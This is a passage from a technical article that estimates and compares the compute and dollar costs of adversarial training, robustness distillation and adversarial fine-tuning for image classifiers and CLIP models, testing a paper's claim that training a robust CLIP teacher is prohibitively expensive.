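The K+1 rule would be accurate for a program that computes weight gradients at every attack step and then discards them. Both estimates assume that robust and ordinary training need the same number of updates.

### "Free" adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues' method computes the pixel gradient and the weight gradients in the same backward pass, then uses the first to change the perturbation and the second to update the network. This gives only one attack step per update, so the method trains on each batch m times in a row to let the perturbation build up. It also divides the number of epochs by m, which keeps the total number of updates the same.

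On CIFAR-10, training with m = 8 replays took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for PGD-7 training. The network was 46.82% accurate under PGD-20 attack, slightly better than the 45.84% from PGD-7 training. Fewer replays gave a weaker defence (33.92% at m = 2), while more replays lowered accuracy on clean images.

Free training did less well on ImageNet. At 4/255, a ResNet-50 had 31.82% accuracy under a PGD-100 attack with free training and 36.32% with PGD-2 training, which took about three and a half times as long. Researchers still use free training in place of PGD training to save compute, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

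### Single-step training and its sudden failures

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) revisited the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step. Earlier networks trained with FGSM had no resistance to PGD. Wong and colleagues started each perturbation at a random point within the 8/255 budget, then took one step of 10/255. Each update takes two forward and two backward passes, so an epoch takes about twice the compute of an ordinary one.

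They also made training much shorter by using half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. A ResNet-18 reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in about 6 minutes on one GPU, while the original PGD-7 code of Mądry and colleagues took 4,966 minutes on their hardware. The single-step attack explains only a small part of that difference. PGD-7 training with the same shortcuts and the same small network reached 45% in 17 minutes, so the single-step attack made training less than three times faster.

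PGD training also remained more robust when it ran for longer, reaching 50.69% in 69 minutes, compared with 46.06% in 12 minutes for single-step training and 46.18% in 21 minutes for free training. On ImageNet at 4/255, single-step training gave 30.18% after 12 hours, close to the 31.08% that free training gave after 52 hours.

In single-step training, accuracy under PGD can suddenly drop to 0%, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting, by contrast, is gradual and affects only the test images. FGSM training without the random start ended with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. Training with a random start followed by a step of 16/255 also ended with 0.00% robust accuracy.

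A single-step attack finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is nearly linear within the perturbation budget. The network can learn a curved loss surface on which one full-sized step barely raises the loss, while PGD's smaller steps still find perturbations that raise it sharply. Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps by exposing the network to more varied perturbations. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tested this with a modified form of PGD-10 training and concluded that variety is not crucial. It attributes the benefit to smaller perturbations, for which the linear approximation is more accurate.

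The arithmetic supports this explanation. With a random start and a step of 10/255, pixel values change by about 6.9/255 on average. With a step of 16/255, every value changes by the full 8/255, as it does without a random start, and both versions failed.

The random start helps, but it does not prevent the collapse at larger budgets. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it only delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a network can recover if the program detects the collapse and switches to PGD for a few batches. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes several later fixes, including GradAlign, which trains the network to have similar gradients at the clean and attacked images. This keeps the loss closer to a straight line.

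### What a distillation step costs

The table applies the finer count, with a 10-step attack, to Goldblum and colleagues' WideResNet teacher and MobileNetV2 student. One unit is a forward pass through the student. A forward pass through the teacher takes about 70 times as many operations, so it counts as 70 units.

| Method | Student | Teacher | Total per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3 | 0 | 3 |
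| PGD-10 adversarial training | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Clean distillation | 3 | 70 | 73 |
| ARD | 23 | 70 | 93 |
| SAAD | 26 | 210 | 236 |
| AdaAD | 23 | 1,470 | 1,493 |

ARD takes as much compute as adversarial training plus one teacher pass. RSLAD takes only slightly more than ARD, because its target stays the same throughout the attack.

In AdaAD, the ten forward and backward passes through the teacher during the attack take 1,400 units of compute, and one more forward pass for the training loss takes 70. SAAD avoids most of this compute by calculating the teacher's gradient once, at the clean image, and using it to estimate how the teacher's logit for the correct class changes during the attack.

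Actual differences in running time are smaller than these counts suggest. With a WideResNet-34-10 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, Lee and colleagues measured 12.12 minutes per epoch for AdaAD and 2.42 for a version that attacks only the student, a factor of 5.0 rather than the 7.9 predicted by the same counting method. In another setup, Lee and Chung completed 17.76 epochs per hour with ARD, 4.83 with SAAD and 1.23 with AdaAD. ARD needed 4.7 GB of GPU memory, while AdaAD needed 26.8 GB and SAAD almost as much.

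In clean distillation and ARD, the teacher only processes clean images, so storing its outputs in advance can reduce its share of the compute. Goldblum and colleagues report 41.09 hours for adversarial training, 41.06 for ARD and 5.13 for clean distillation. These times match the student column of the table much better than the totals, so they probably leave out the teacher passes.

Random crops and flips make storing the teacher's outputs less useful for training a single student. The usual CIFAR-10 crops shift the image by up to four pixels in each direction, which together with flips gives 162 versions of each image. Storing the outputs for all of them takes 162 teacher passes per image, compared with 200 for running the teacher during 200 epochs of training. Storage saves more compute when later students reuse the outputs.

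Goldblum and colleagues also combined ARD with free training. A MobileNetV2 student took 5.15 hours to train this way and reached 37.07% robust accuracy. Free training without a teacher reached 23.13% with the same number of replays, and full ARD reached 50.42%. The teacher added much more robustness in this faster training than it did with a full attack.

### When a teacher pays for itself

Goldblum and colleagues argue that distillation saves time when one teacher serves many students, because only the teacher needs adversarial training. Let C_T be the cost of preparing the teacher, C_A the cost of adversarially training one student, and C_D the cost of distilling one student. Distillation is cheaper in total when the number of students n satisfies

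$$n > \frac{C_T}{C_A - C_D}$$

If all networks train for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, training the teacher with PGD-10 takes 23 × 70 = 1,610 units of compute per image and epoch, and storing its outputs adds about 57. Each student then takes 3 units instead of 23, so distillation saves compute overall from the 84th student onward. Without stored outputs, it never saves compute, because clean distillation takes 73 units per student and adversarial training only 23.

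Measured in GPU time, distillation breaks even after far fewer students. Clean distillation saved Goldblum and colleagues 36 hours per student. Wong and colleagues estimated that the original PGD-7 code takes 83 hours to train a wide ResNet on the same model of GPU. A 10-step attack would increase this to about 112 hours, so four students would save more time than the teacher takes to train. GPUs probably run MobileNetV2's many small operations much less efficiently than a wide ResNet's large ones, so the factor of 70 greatly overstates the difference in training time.

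These savings apply only to clean distillation, which often transfers little robustness. Adversarial distillation transfers more, but each student takes as much compute as adversarial training, even when the teacher's outputs are stored. Training the teacher therefore adds to the total compute, however many students are distilled from it, in exchange for robustness.

Adversarial training methods that use less compute also weaken the argument for distillation. Single-step training takes 5 units per image, so clean distillation saves only 2 units per student and the break-even point rises from 84 students to more than 800. Free training takes about as much compute as clean distillation, so distillation saves nothing.

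Distillation saves compute more reliably after training, if the alternative is to deploy the teacher. Classifying an image takes 1 unit of compute with the student and 70 with the teacher. Distilling one student with ARD for 200 epochs takes about 930 million units, even if the program runs the teacher for every batch. The student saves that much after classifying 13.5 million images.

Most users do not have to train a teacher, because the RobustBench leaderboard provides the weights of many robust classifiers. Lee and colleagues took teachers from it. With a downloaded teacher, C_T covers only storing the teacher's outputs, so clean distillation breaks even at the third student by operation count and at the first by GPU time. However, the user has to accept the teacher's fixed list of classes, and its perturbation budget may not suit the intended use. A highly ranked model is also not guaranteed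 to be a good teacher.

### Why robust teachers are large and need so much data

The strongest of these public teachers took far more compute to train than assumed in the break-even example. Bartoldson and colleagues trained this WideResNet-94-16, which has 366 million parameters, on 500 million samples, 10,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. Seven of every eight samples came from image generators, and the rest were real images. The model reached 73.71% robust accuracy, a record for CIFAR-10 at the time.

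They chose these sizes using scaling laws, which predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. They fitted the laws to training runs with 6 to 316 million parameters and 5 to 100 million images. One version is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E' is the loss that remains however large both become. Both B' and E' depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

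Increasing only the network size N or only the number of training images D soon stops helping, because the other term in the fitted law remains. Under that law, the best way to use ten times as much compute is to make the network about 3.0 times as large and train it on about 3.3 times as many images. Strong teachers therefore need to be large and to train on far more data than CIFAR-10 contains.

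Bartoldson and colleagues estimate the total compute, in floating-point operations (FLOPs), as

$$C \approx 7822\,N D$$

For language models, the usual estimate is 6ND, where D is the number of tokens. The factor is much higher here because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in an image, and because adversarial training multiplies the number of passes. With this higher factor, the formula gives about 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPs for the 73.71% network, which classifies 32-by-32-pixel images into ten classes. This is roughly 1/28 of the compute that Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for the language model Llama 7B. Tens of thousands of clean-distilled MobileNetV2 students would be needed before the operations saved matched those used to train the network.

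Some earlier teachers were larger than necessary. The previous record on the same type of network was 70.69%, with 267 million parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% with 79 million parameters and the same training compute by using more data. They estimate that training a network half the best size for a given compute budget takes only about 10% more compute. A smaller teacher takes less compute to run during distillation, so it could soon save more compute than the extra training used.

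Further gains from scale seem to require far more compute. The scaling laws predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take around 10<sup>30</sup> FLOPs. This is about 700 million times the compute of their best network, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. The human figure is also rough, because three members of the research team classified only the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong, and the calculation assumes that they would have classified all the others correctly. The predicted ceiling is still plausible, because 727 of those images no longer clearly showed the original object.

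*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives little reason to expect that a larger model can do without adversarial training. Across many kinds of vision models, those with ten times as many parameters had an attack success rate about 13 percentage points lower, largely regardless of how they were trained. But this figure is an average over random noise, masks, image corruptions and similar changes, which are much easier to withstand than PGD. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 has about 0.05% accuracy on ImageNet under PGD-50 at 2/255, according to Shafahi and colleagues.

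## The cost of training a robust CLIP teacher from scratch

The teachers in the break-even calculation classify 32-by-32-pixel images into a fixed list of classes. A robust CLIP teacher has to handle much larger images and arbitrary text. Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, argue that the cost of making one keeps the usual form of robustness distillation from working for such models. Their argument has four premises:

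1. A student gets robustness from distillation only if its teacher is robust.
2. A teacher becomes robust only through adversarial training.
3. For a model like CLIP, this means adversarial training from scratch, at the scale of the original pre-training.
4. Adversarial training at that scale is prohibitively expensive.

Fu and colleagues support the first premise by citing Goldblum and colleagues, who found that non-robust teachers produce non-robust students. Fu and colleagues' method does not depend on the second premise, because it uses an ordinary CLIP as the teacher. They support the third by saying that adversarial fine-tuning, which takes less compute, often gives unsatisfactory results. For the fourth, they give no estimate, only the phrase "prohibitively high". That claim can be checked, because researchers had already trained a robust CLIP from scratch and published the details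 a year earlier.

### What multiplies the cost

CLIP's larger image encoders are vision transformers, which process each square patch of an image as one token. The number of arithmetic operations needed to train such an encoder adversarially is roughly

$$C \approx 6\,P \cdot D \cdot \left(\frac{r}{p}\right)^2 (K+1)$$

where P is the number of parameters, D the number of images processed (counting repeats), r the width of the image in pixels, p the width of a patch, and K the number of attack steps. The 6 stands for the operations per parameter and token in one forward and one backward pass. The last factor is the K+1 rule, which slightly overstates the cost of an attack.

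OpenAI trained its CLIP models for 32 passes over 400 million image-text pairs, so each model processed 12.8 billion images. The strongest robust ImageNet classifiers before 2024 were trained on at most 384 million images, counting repeats. Newer models use larger datasets. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* lists contrastively trained models with datasets of 400 million to 22 billion pairs.

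OpenAI's largest vision transformer, ViT-L/14, has about 300 million parameters in its image encoder. The next standard size, ViT-H/14, has about 630 million. The WideResNet-34-10 used as a teacher on CIFAR-10 has 46 million.

**Resolution.** The "14" in these names is the patch width in pixels. An image 112 pixels wide gives 8 × 8 = 64 tokens, a width of 224 gives 256, and a width of 336 gives 576. Tripling the width gives nine times as many tokens, which multiplies the compute by nine, or slightly more because each token is also compared with all the others.

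CLIP's contrastive loss compares every image in a batch with every caption, but this takes little arithmetic. With 32,768 captions and vectors of about 1,000 numbers, the comparisons take about 67 million operations per image, while one forward pass through ViT-H/14 takes about 81 billion, even at 112 pixels. However, large batches have to be split across many chips, and half of the loss measures how well the model matches a given caption to the right image in the batch, so every attacked image affects the loss of the others. The chips therefore have to exchange image vectors at each attack step as well as at each weight update.

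### The cost of ordinary CLIP models

Training CLIP took a lot of compute even without adversarial attacks. Radford and colleagues report that their largest vision transformer took 12 days on 256 V100 GPUs, or 3,072 GPU-days. Their largest convolutional network took 18 days on 592 V100 GPUs, or 10,656 GPU-days.

OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP, made similar models public. *LAION-5B* (2022) reproduced several sizes of CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, using 128 to 400 A100 GPUs of a German supercomputer. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) extended this to two billion pairs and found that accuracy keeps improving as a power law in model size, data and compute, which encourages even larger runs. *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (Li, Wang and Xie, 2023) calls the cost of ordinary CLIP training "prohibitively high".

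Li and colleagues also found that larger encoders need fewer tokens per image and per caption during most of training, which reduces the compute required. By shortening both, they trained a ViT-G/14, which is larger than ViT-H/14, to 83.0% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet about 33 times faster than its OpenCLIP counterpart. They also trained a smaller model to 69.3% in about four days on eight A100 GPUs. Using fewer tokens saves even more compute in adversarial training, because it reduces the work in every attack step.

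### How ΔCLIP was trained

The best-documented robust CLIP trained from scratch is ΔCLIP, from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*. It has a ViT-H/14 image encoder and trained on DataComp-1B, a public collection of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. The training objective puts the contrastive loss into the usual min-max formula:

$$\min_{\theta^I}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ L_{\mathrm{con}}(x+\delta,\, y)$$

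Here x is a whole batch of images, y is the set of their captions, and θ^I is the set of weights of the image encoder. The attack changes the images so that they match the wrong captions, and training restores the right matches.

Small changes in similarity are enough for such an attack to succeed. Suppose a batch contains captioned photographs of a dog and a car, and the dog photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.10 to the car's. At a temperature of 0.01, close to the value CLIP models learn, the model gives the right caption a probability of almost 1. If the attack moves the similarities to 0.18 and 0.22, the probability falls to 0.018.

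Wang, Xie and colleagues trained only the image encoder against attacks. They first trained the text encoder on clean data with the same schedule, then froze it. A frozen text encoder needs no backward pass, and its caption vectors stay the same through all the attack steps on a batch. They also replaced half of the web captions with synthetic ones and added a second loss that trains the model to generate captions, because it improved both clean and robust accuracy in early experiments.

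The adversarial training had three stages. Most of it used small images and a two-step attack, and only the last 2% of samples were at full resolution. A token-pass in the table is one forward and one backward pass of a single image token through the encoder.

| Stage | Image width | Tokens per image | Images processed | Attack | Budget | Token-passes without attack | Token-passes with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
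| 1 | 112 | 64 | 5.12 billion | PGD-2 | 4/255 | 328 billion | 983 billion |
| 2 | 224 | 256 | 512 million | PGD-3 | 4/255 | 131 billion | 524 billion |
| 3 | 336 | 576 | 128 million | PGD-4 | 8/255 | 74 billion | 369 billion |
| Total | | | 5.76 billion | | | 532 billion | 1,876 billion |

The attacks multiplied the compute by 3.5 on this count, or by 2.7 on the finer one. Both are well below the 5 to 10 times that Wang, Xie and colleagues give as typical for adversarial training. Their range fits the longer attacks that most researchers use (PGD-10 multiplies compute by 7.7 or 11, depending on the count), but their own training used only two to four steps.

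The low resolution saved more than the weak attacks did:

| Schedule for the same 5.76 billion images | Token-passes | Relative to ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ΔCLIP's image sizes, no attack | 532 billion | 0.28 |
| ΔCLIP | 1,876 billion | 1 |
| 336 pixels throughout, no attack | 3,318 billion | 1.8 |
| ΔCLIP's image sizes, PGD-10 throughout | 5,857 billion | 3.1 |
| 336 pixels throughout, ΔCLIP's attacks | 10,396 billion | 5.5 |
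| 336 pixels and PGD-10 throughout | 36,495 billion | 19.5 |

Training a robust model with these shortcuts takes little more than half the compute of training a non-robust one on the same images at full resolution. The last row gives the compute needed to apply the standard CIFAR-10 recipe to CLIP unchanged.

### A week on 256 chips

The run took about a week on what Wang, Xie and colleagues call a TPU v4-512 pod. According to Google Cloud's *TPU v4* documentation, the number in such a name is the number of TensorCores, and each chip has two, so a v4-512 has 256 chips. A week is then about 43,000 chip-hours, or 1,790 chip-days. Reading 512 as the number of chips would double this estimate.

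This roughly agrees with the token count. With 632 million parameters, 1,876 billion token-passes take about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. At their peak rate of 275 trillion operations per second, 256 chips could do about 4.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in a week, so the training used 17% of their capacity by this count. That share is low, but the count leaves out the text encoder, the caption-generating loss and the time chips spend waiting for data. The most robust CIFAR-10 teacher of Bartoldson and colleagues took an estimated 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, only five times fewer.

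ΔCLIP's training compute was also modest compared with that of OpenAI's CLIP models, which were trained without attacks. OpenAI's largest vision transformer took 3,072 V100-days in 2021, equivalent to about 1,400 TPU v4 chip-days at peak speed. Adversarially training ΔCLIP's larger encoder took only about 1.3 times as much hardware time. OpenAI's largest convolutional network took the equivalent of about 4,800 chip-days, or 2.7 times as many as ΔCLIP, but it processed many more images at a higher resolution, so the comparison does not mean that robustness adds no compute. Still, "pre-training scale" covers a wide range of compute, and an efficient robust run can use less than an inefficient ordinary one.

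The week may not include training the text encoder on clean data. If it does not, and if that run used an image encoder of the same size, the run added at most 532 billion token-passes, or 28%.

### What the shortcuts give up

The 19-fold reduction would not be worthwhile if training with small images and weak attacks made the model much less robust. Zeyu Wang, who led ΔCLIP, had already tested this with colleagues in a project called AdvXL, described in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). They trained a ViT-B/16, a fairly small vision transformer, on ImageNet, first in a long stage with reduced images and then in a short fine-tuning stage at 224 pixels.

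Training at 224 pixels throughout gave 54.5% accuracy under PGD-20 at 4/255. Shrinking the images to 112 pixels in the first stage cut that stage's compute by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy to 52.5%. Hiding a random three quarters of the patches instead saved the same amount of compute but lowered robust accuracy to 46.5%, presumably because a shrunken image keeps more of the content than a few visible patches do.

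Robust accuracy was 52.5% whether the first stage used one attack step or three, when the short second stage used PGD-3. Without the second stage, the model trained on 112-pixel images had only 39.3% robust accuracy, and spending the same compute on a longer first stage was much less effective. If one attack step in the first stage is also enough for large encoders, ΔCLIP could have used PGD-1 there and saved another 17%.

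Wang, Li and colleagues then used the compute they saved to scale up training. For web images, which have captions but no class labels, they used the contrastive loss with a frozen CLIP text encoder, the design ΔCLIP later used. All the models in the table were also trained on ImageNet.

| Encoder | Additional data | Compute (ViT-B/16 = 1) | Clean | PGD-20 at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
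| ViT-L/16 | none | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, 13 million images | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | the same, longer training | 6.8 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M, 400 million pairs | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion pairs | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

More varied data helped even at the same compute, as the second and third rows show. The gain from a larger encoder depended on the data. ViT-H/14 was only 0.2 points more robust than ViT-L/16 when both were trained on ImageNet alone, but 2.2 points more with ImageNet-21K. This is one reason to do adversarial training at web scale rather than train a large encoder on a small labelled dataset.

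The largest model that Wang, Li and colleagues trained, a ViT-g/14 with a billion parameters, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, where the previous record was 59.6%, and 83.9% on clean images. It took about 12 times as much compute as the previous record holder. They estimate that using full resolution and strong attacks on all 5.12 billion images would have taken about 20 times as much compute as their own run, and they call that infeasible. They have come closest to training such a model by brute force, and they agree with the fourth premise.

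AdvXL trained its ViT-H/14 with about 607 billion token-passes, a third as many as ΔCLIP used for its own. The first stage saved compute by using images 84 pixels wide, which give only 36 tokens each. This count of token-passes times the number of parameters is within 3% of the compute that the paper reports, so counting tokens seems to be a fair method. However, the finished AdvXL models are ImageNet classifiers, so their 71.0% is not a zero-shot result, and they can give a student soft labels only for 1,000 fixed classes, not for arbitrary texts.

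### What ΔCLIP's compute bought

ΔCLIP can still classify images from text prompts, as CLIP does. Without training on ImageNet's labels, it reaches 74.8% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 60.0% robust accuracy at 4/255. In the table, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at the same resolution has 0% robust accuracy on every dataset.

| Dataset | OpenAI CLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 74.8% | 60.0% |
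| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) | 89.1% | 91.3% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be difficult) | 77.5% | 46.1% | 21.6% |
| ObjectNet (household objects in odd positions) | 71.7% | 63.3% | 42.9% |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 79.4% | 91.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 95.1% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.4% | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61.4% | 37.8% | 5.0% |

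The attack combined two of AutoAttack's PGD variants, with 100 steps each, on 1,000 random images per dataset. With this sample size, the ImageNet figure is uncertain by about three points either way. The CIFAR-10 figure is not comparable with the robust accuracies of CIFAR-10 classifiers under attacks of up to 8/255, because the maximum perturbation here is half as large.

At the same budget, TeCoA, the best fine-tuned CLIP in the comparison, had 42.5% robust accuracy on ImageNet. The gap was far larger on Stanford Cars, where ΔCLIP had 88.0% and the next-best model, FARE, had 12.7%. Part of ΔCLIP's lead may come from its larger encoder and higher resolution, because the fine-tuned models were all ViT-L/14 at 224 pixels, but a 75-point gap is too large for that to be the main explanation.

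Wang, Xie and colleagues are too generous in saying that ΔCLIP's robustness comes with little or no loss of clean accuracy. ΔCLIP has about twice as many parameters as the OpenAI model and was trained on a larger public dataset with better captions. A model with those advantages but no adversarial training would probably have clean accuracy well above 74.8%. The ViT-G/14 of Li and colleagues, which is larger still, reached 83.0% with efficient clean training.

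ΔCLIP also performs poorly on some datasets. It scored 46.1% on ImageNet-A, 31 points below OpenAI's model but close to an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 (46.5%). Wang, Xie and colleagues attribute OpenAI's lead to its private training data. That does not explain ΔCLIP's weakness on EuroSAT, where the OpenCLIP model scored 62.3%. ΔCLIP's robust accuracy on EuroSAT is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, and below that of some fine-tuned models.

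### For whom the cost is prohibitive

Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing*, which covers jobs that wait for free capacity, allows a rough conversion into dollars. It lists no price for TPU v4, so the table uses peak speeds to convert ΔCLIP's 43,000 chip-hours into hours on other chips. The peak speeds of the newer TPUs come from Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family*.

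| Chip | Peak teraflops | Chip-hours needed | Price per hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 GPU | 312 | 37,900 | $2.00 | $76,000 |
| TPU v5p | 459 | 25,800 | $2.10 | $54,000 |
| TPU v6e | 918 | 12,900 | $1.35 | $17,000 |

The conversion assumes that every chip achieves the same share of its peak speed. This is optimistic for the v6e, whose memory speed has grown much less than its arithmetic speed. Training the text encoder separately could raise the cost range to about $22,000 to $97,000. These figures exclude failed runs and preliminary experiments, which in research can easily cost more than the final run. The brute-force schedule, with PGD-10 at 336 pixels throughout, would cost between $340,000 and $1.5 million and occupy the same 256 chips for more than four months.

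Many academic groups cannot afford these sums. Fu and colleagues trained their own models on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. At the same share of its peak speed, that card would need about 19 years to repeat ΔCLIP's training. A better-equipped project, *LAION-BVD* (2026), used 2,187 A100-hours to train all its small CLIP models, about a seventeenth of what ΔCLIP's training would need on A100s.

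But the cost is not "prohibitive" for every academic group. ΔCLIP, from UC Santa Cruz and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, acknowledges cloud credits from Google and Amazon and access to a Google programme that gives researchers TPU time. AdvXL also relied on donated compute. For a company that would pre-train its own CLIP models anyway, the relevant cost is the extra amount spent on robustness. If attacks multiplied the compute by 2.7 to 3.5, they account for about 27,000 to 31,000 of ΔCLIP's 43,000 chip-hours, or less than $60,000 at any of the prices in the table.

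The fourth premise is therefore true for a laboratory with a few GPUs, and for almost everyone if adversarial pre-training means full resolution and ten attack steps throughout. It is false for a well-funded group that uses the known shortcuts. It also matters less than it seems to, because once one group has trained a robust model, others can use its weights. The weights of ΔCLIP's ViT-H/14 are public on Hugging Face's *delta_clip_h14_336* page, under a licence that permits commercial use with attribution. Hugging Face's *delta clip l14 224* page offers a smaller version, a ViT-L/14 for 224-pixel images, under the same licence, but it copies the larger model's description and gives no accuracies for the smaller one. AdvXL's two largest models are also free to download, from UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* repository.

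Someone who downloads ΔCLIP has to run the teacher but doesn't have to train it. Suppose the student is a ViT-B/32, a small CLIP encoder with 88 million parameters that turns a 224-pixel image into 49 tokens. One forward pass through ΔCLIP's ViT-H/14 at 336 pixels takes as much arithmetic as about 84 passes through the student. This ratio is slightly larger than the one for the WideResNet and MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10. With the ViT-L/14 version of ΔCLIP, the ratio is about 18.

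Reusing an available teacher avoids another large training run only if that teacher suits the task. A developer who wants a robust student for satellite images would gain little from ΔCLIP, which scores 5.0% on EuroSAT. The same applies to anyone who needs resistance to larger perturbations, since the published zero-shot tests stop at 4/255. These users would have to train another teacher at scale or find out how much robustness short fine-tuning can add to an existing model.

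## Cheaper teachers made by fine-tuning a pre-trained CLIP

A developer can train an ordinary CLIP against attacks for a short time instead of training a robust one from scratch. Fu and colleagues reject this option in their third premise, arguing that adversarial fine-tuning often gives unsatisfactory results. The two standard methods, TeCoA and FARE, freeze CLIP's text encoder and train the image encoder, usually on ImageNet. They differ in what the image encoder has to preserve under attack.

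### TeCoA

Mao and colleagues introduced text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA) in 2022. According to the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), they saw that standard adversarial training ruins CLIP's zero-shot ability because it breaks the match between images and texts. TeCoA therefore keeps CLIP's text vectors as the classifier's final layer.

The training program first runs a prompt for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes through the text encoder and stores the resulting vectors. If φ(x) is the embedding (the output vector) of image x, and ψ(t_k) is the text vector for class k, the loss for an image of class y is

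$$L_{\mathrm{TeCoA}}(x, y) = -\log\frac{\exp\left(\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_y))\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\left(\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k))\right)}$$

The formula omits CLIP's temperature. TeCoA applies the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues to this loss and updates only φ.

Mao and colleagues used a small encoder (ViT-B/32), a budget of 1/255, two PGD steps and ten epochs. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) switched to ten PGD steps and two epochs. *Robust CLIP* reports that, at the original budget of 1/255, TeCoA trained this way clearly beat the original TeCoA model on ImageNet and on other datasets. Several later papers use the new settings.

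One problem Schlarmann and colleagues see with TeCoA is that its loss uses only 1,000 texts, so training can distort how images relate to every other text. ImageNet has a single class for sports cars, for example, so TeCoA pulls all photographs of sports cars toward one text vector, and nothing in the loss preserves the differences between a Ferrari and a Porsche. In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a CLIP ViT-L/14 correctly classified 77.9% of clean images from Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, but only 37.9% after TeCoA at 4/255.

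TeCoA can also change the length of the embeddings arbitrarily, because cosine similarity depends only on a vector's direction. This does not affect zero-shot classification, but other software that uses the raw embeddings may stop working properly.

### FARE

Schlarmann and colleagues proposed FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) to avoid both problems. It uses neither labels nor texts:

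$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\left\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\right\|_2^2$$

Here φ_Org is the original image encoder, which stays frozen. The attack searches for the image z whose embedding under the new encoder is farthest from the original embedding of the clean image, and training reduces that distance. The clean image is itself an allowed choice for z, so a loss of zero would mean that the new encoder produces exactly the same embeddings as the original on clean images.

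Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small shift in the embedding also keeps its similarity to every text nearly the same:

$$\left|\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x), \psi(t))\right| \le \frac{2\left\|\phi(x) - \phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\right\|_2}{\max\left(\|\phi(x)\|_2, \|\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2\right)}$$

The bound covers texts that the fine-tuning never used, but it guarantees little unless the shift is very small. If both embeddings have length 10 and lie 0.5 apart, each similarity can change by up to 0.1. A dog photograph with a similarity of 0.30 to "dog" and 0.10 to "car" could then have a similarity of 0.20 to both, so the two classes would tie.

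FARE is a form of adversarial distillation. It resembles RSLAD, but it matches embeddings instead of class probabilities and uses the original CLIP as the teacher. This teacher has no robustness, so the student's robustness must come from training on attacked images.

### What fine-tuning costs

Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that their fine-tuning takes about 0.2% of the compute used to train the original CLIP. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure, since two epochs of ImageNet are about 2.6 million images, or 0.02% of the 12.8 billion that CLIP processed, and a ten-step attack multiplies the work by 11. By the token count used earlier, fine-tuning a ViT-L/14 also takes about 0.2% of ΔCLIP's compute.

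*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) reports actual training times for its fine-tuning method. The table converts these times into dollars at $2.00 per A100-hour, the price used earlier for ΔCLIP.

| Job | Hardware and time | A100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning ViT-B/16 | one A100, about 10 hours | 10 | $20 |
| Fine-tuning ViT-L/14 | four A100s, about 6 days | 576 | $1,150 |
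| ΔCLIP from scratch | estimated | 37,900 | $76,000 |

The ViT-L/14 run took 58 times as many GPU-hours as the ViT-B/16 run, although the larger encoder needs only about five times as much arithmetic per image. The ViT-L/14 run probably used its GPUs inefficiently, and a more efficient run might cost a few hundred dollars or less. Even Fu and colleagues' single RTX 3090 could fine-tune a ViT-L/14 in about two weeks, by the same estimate that gave 19 years for ΔCLIP.

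### What the fine-tuned models lose

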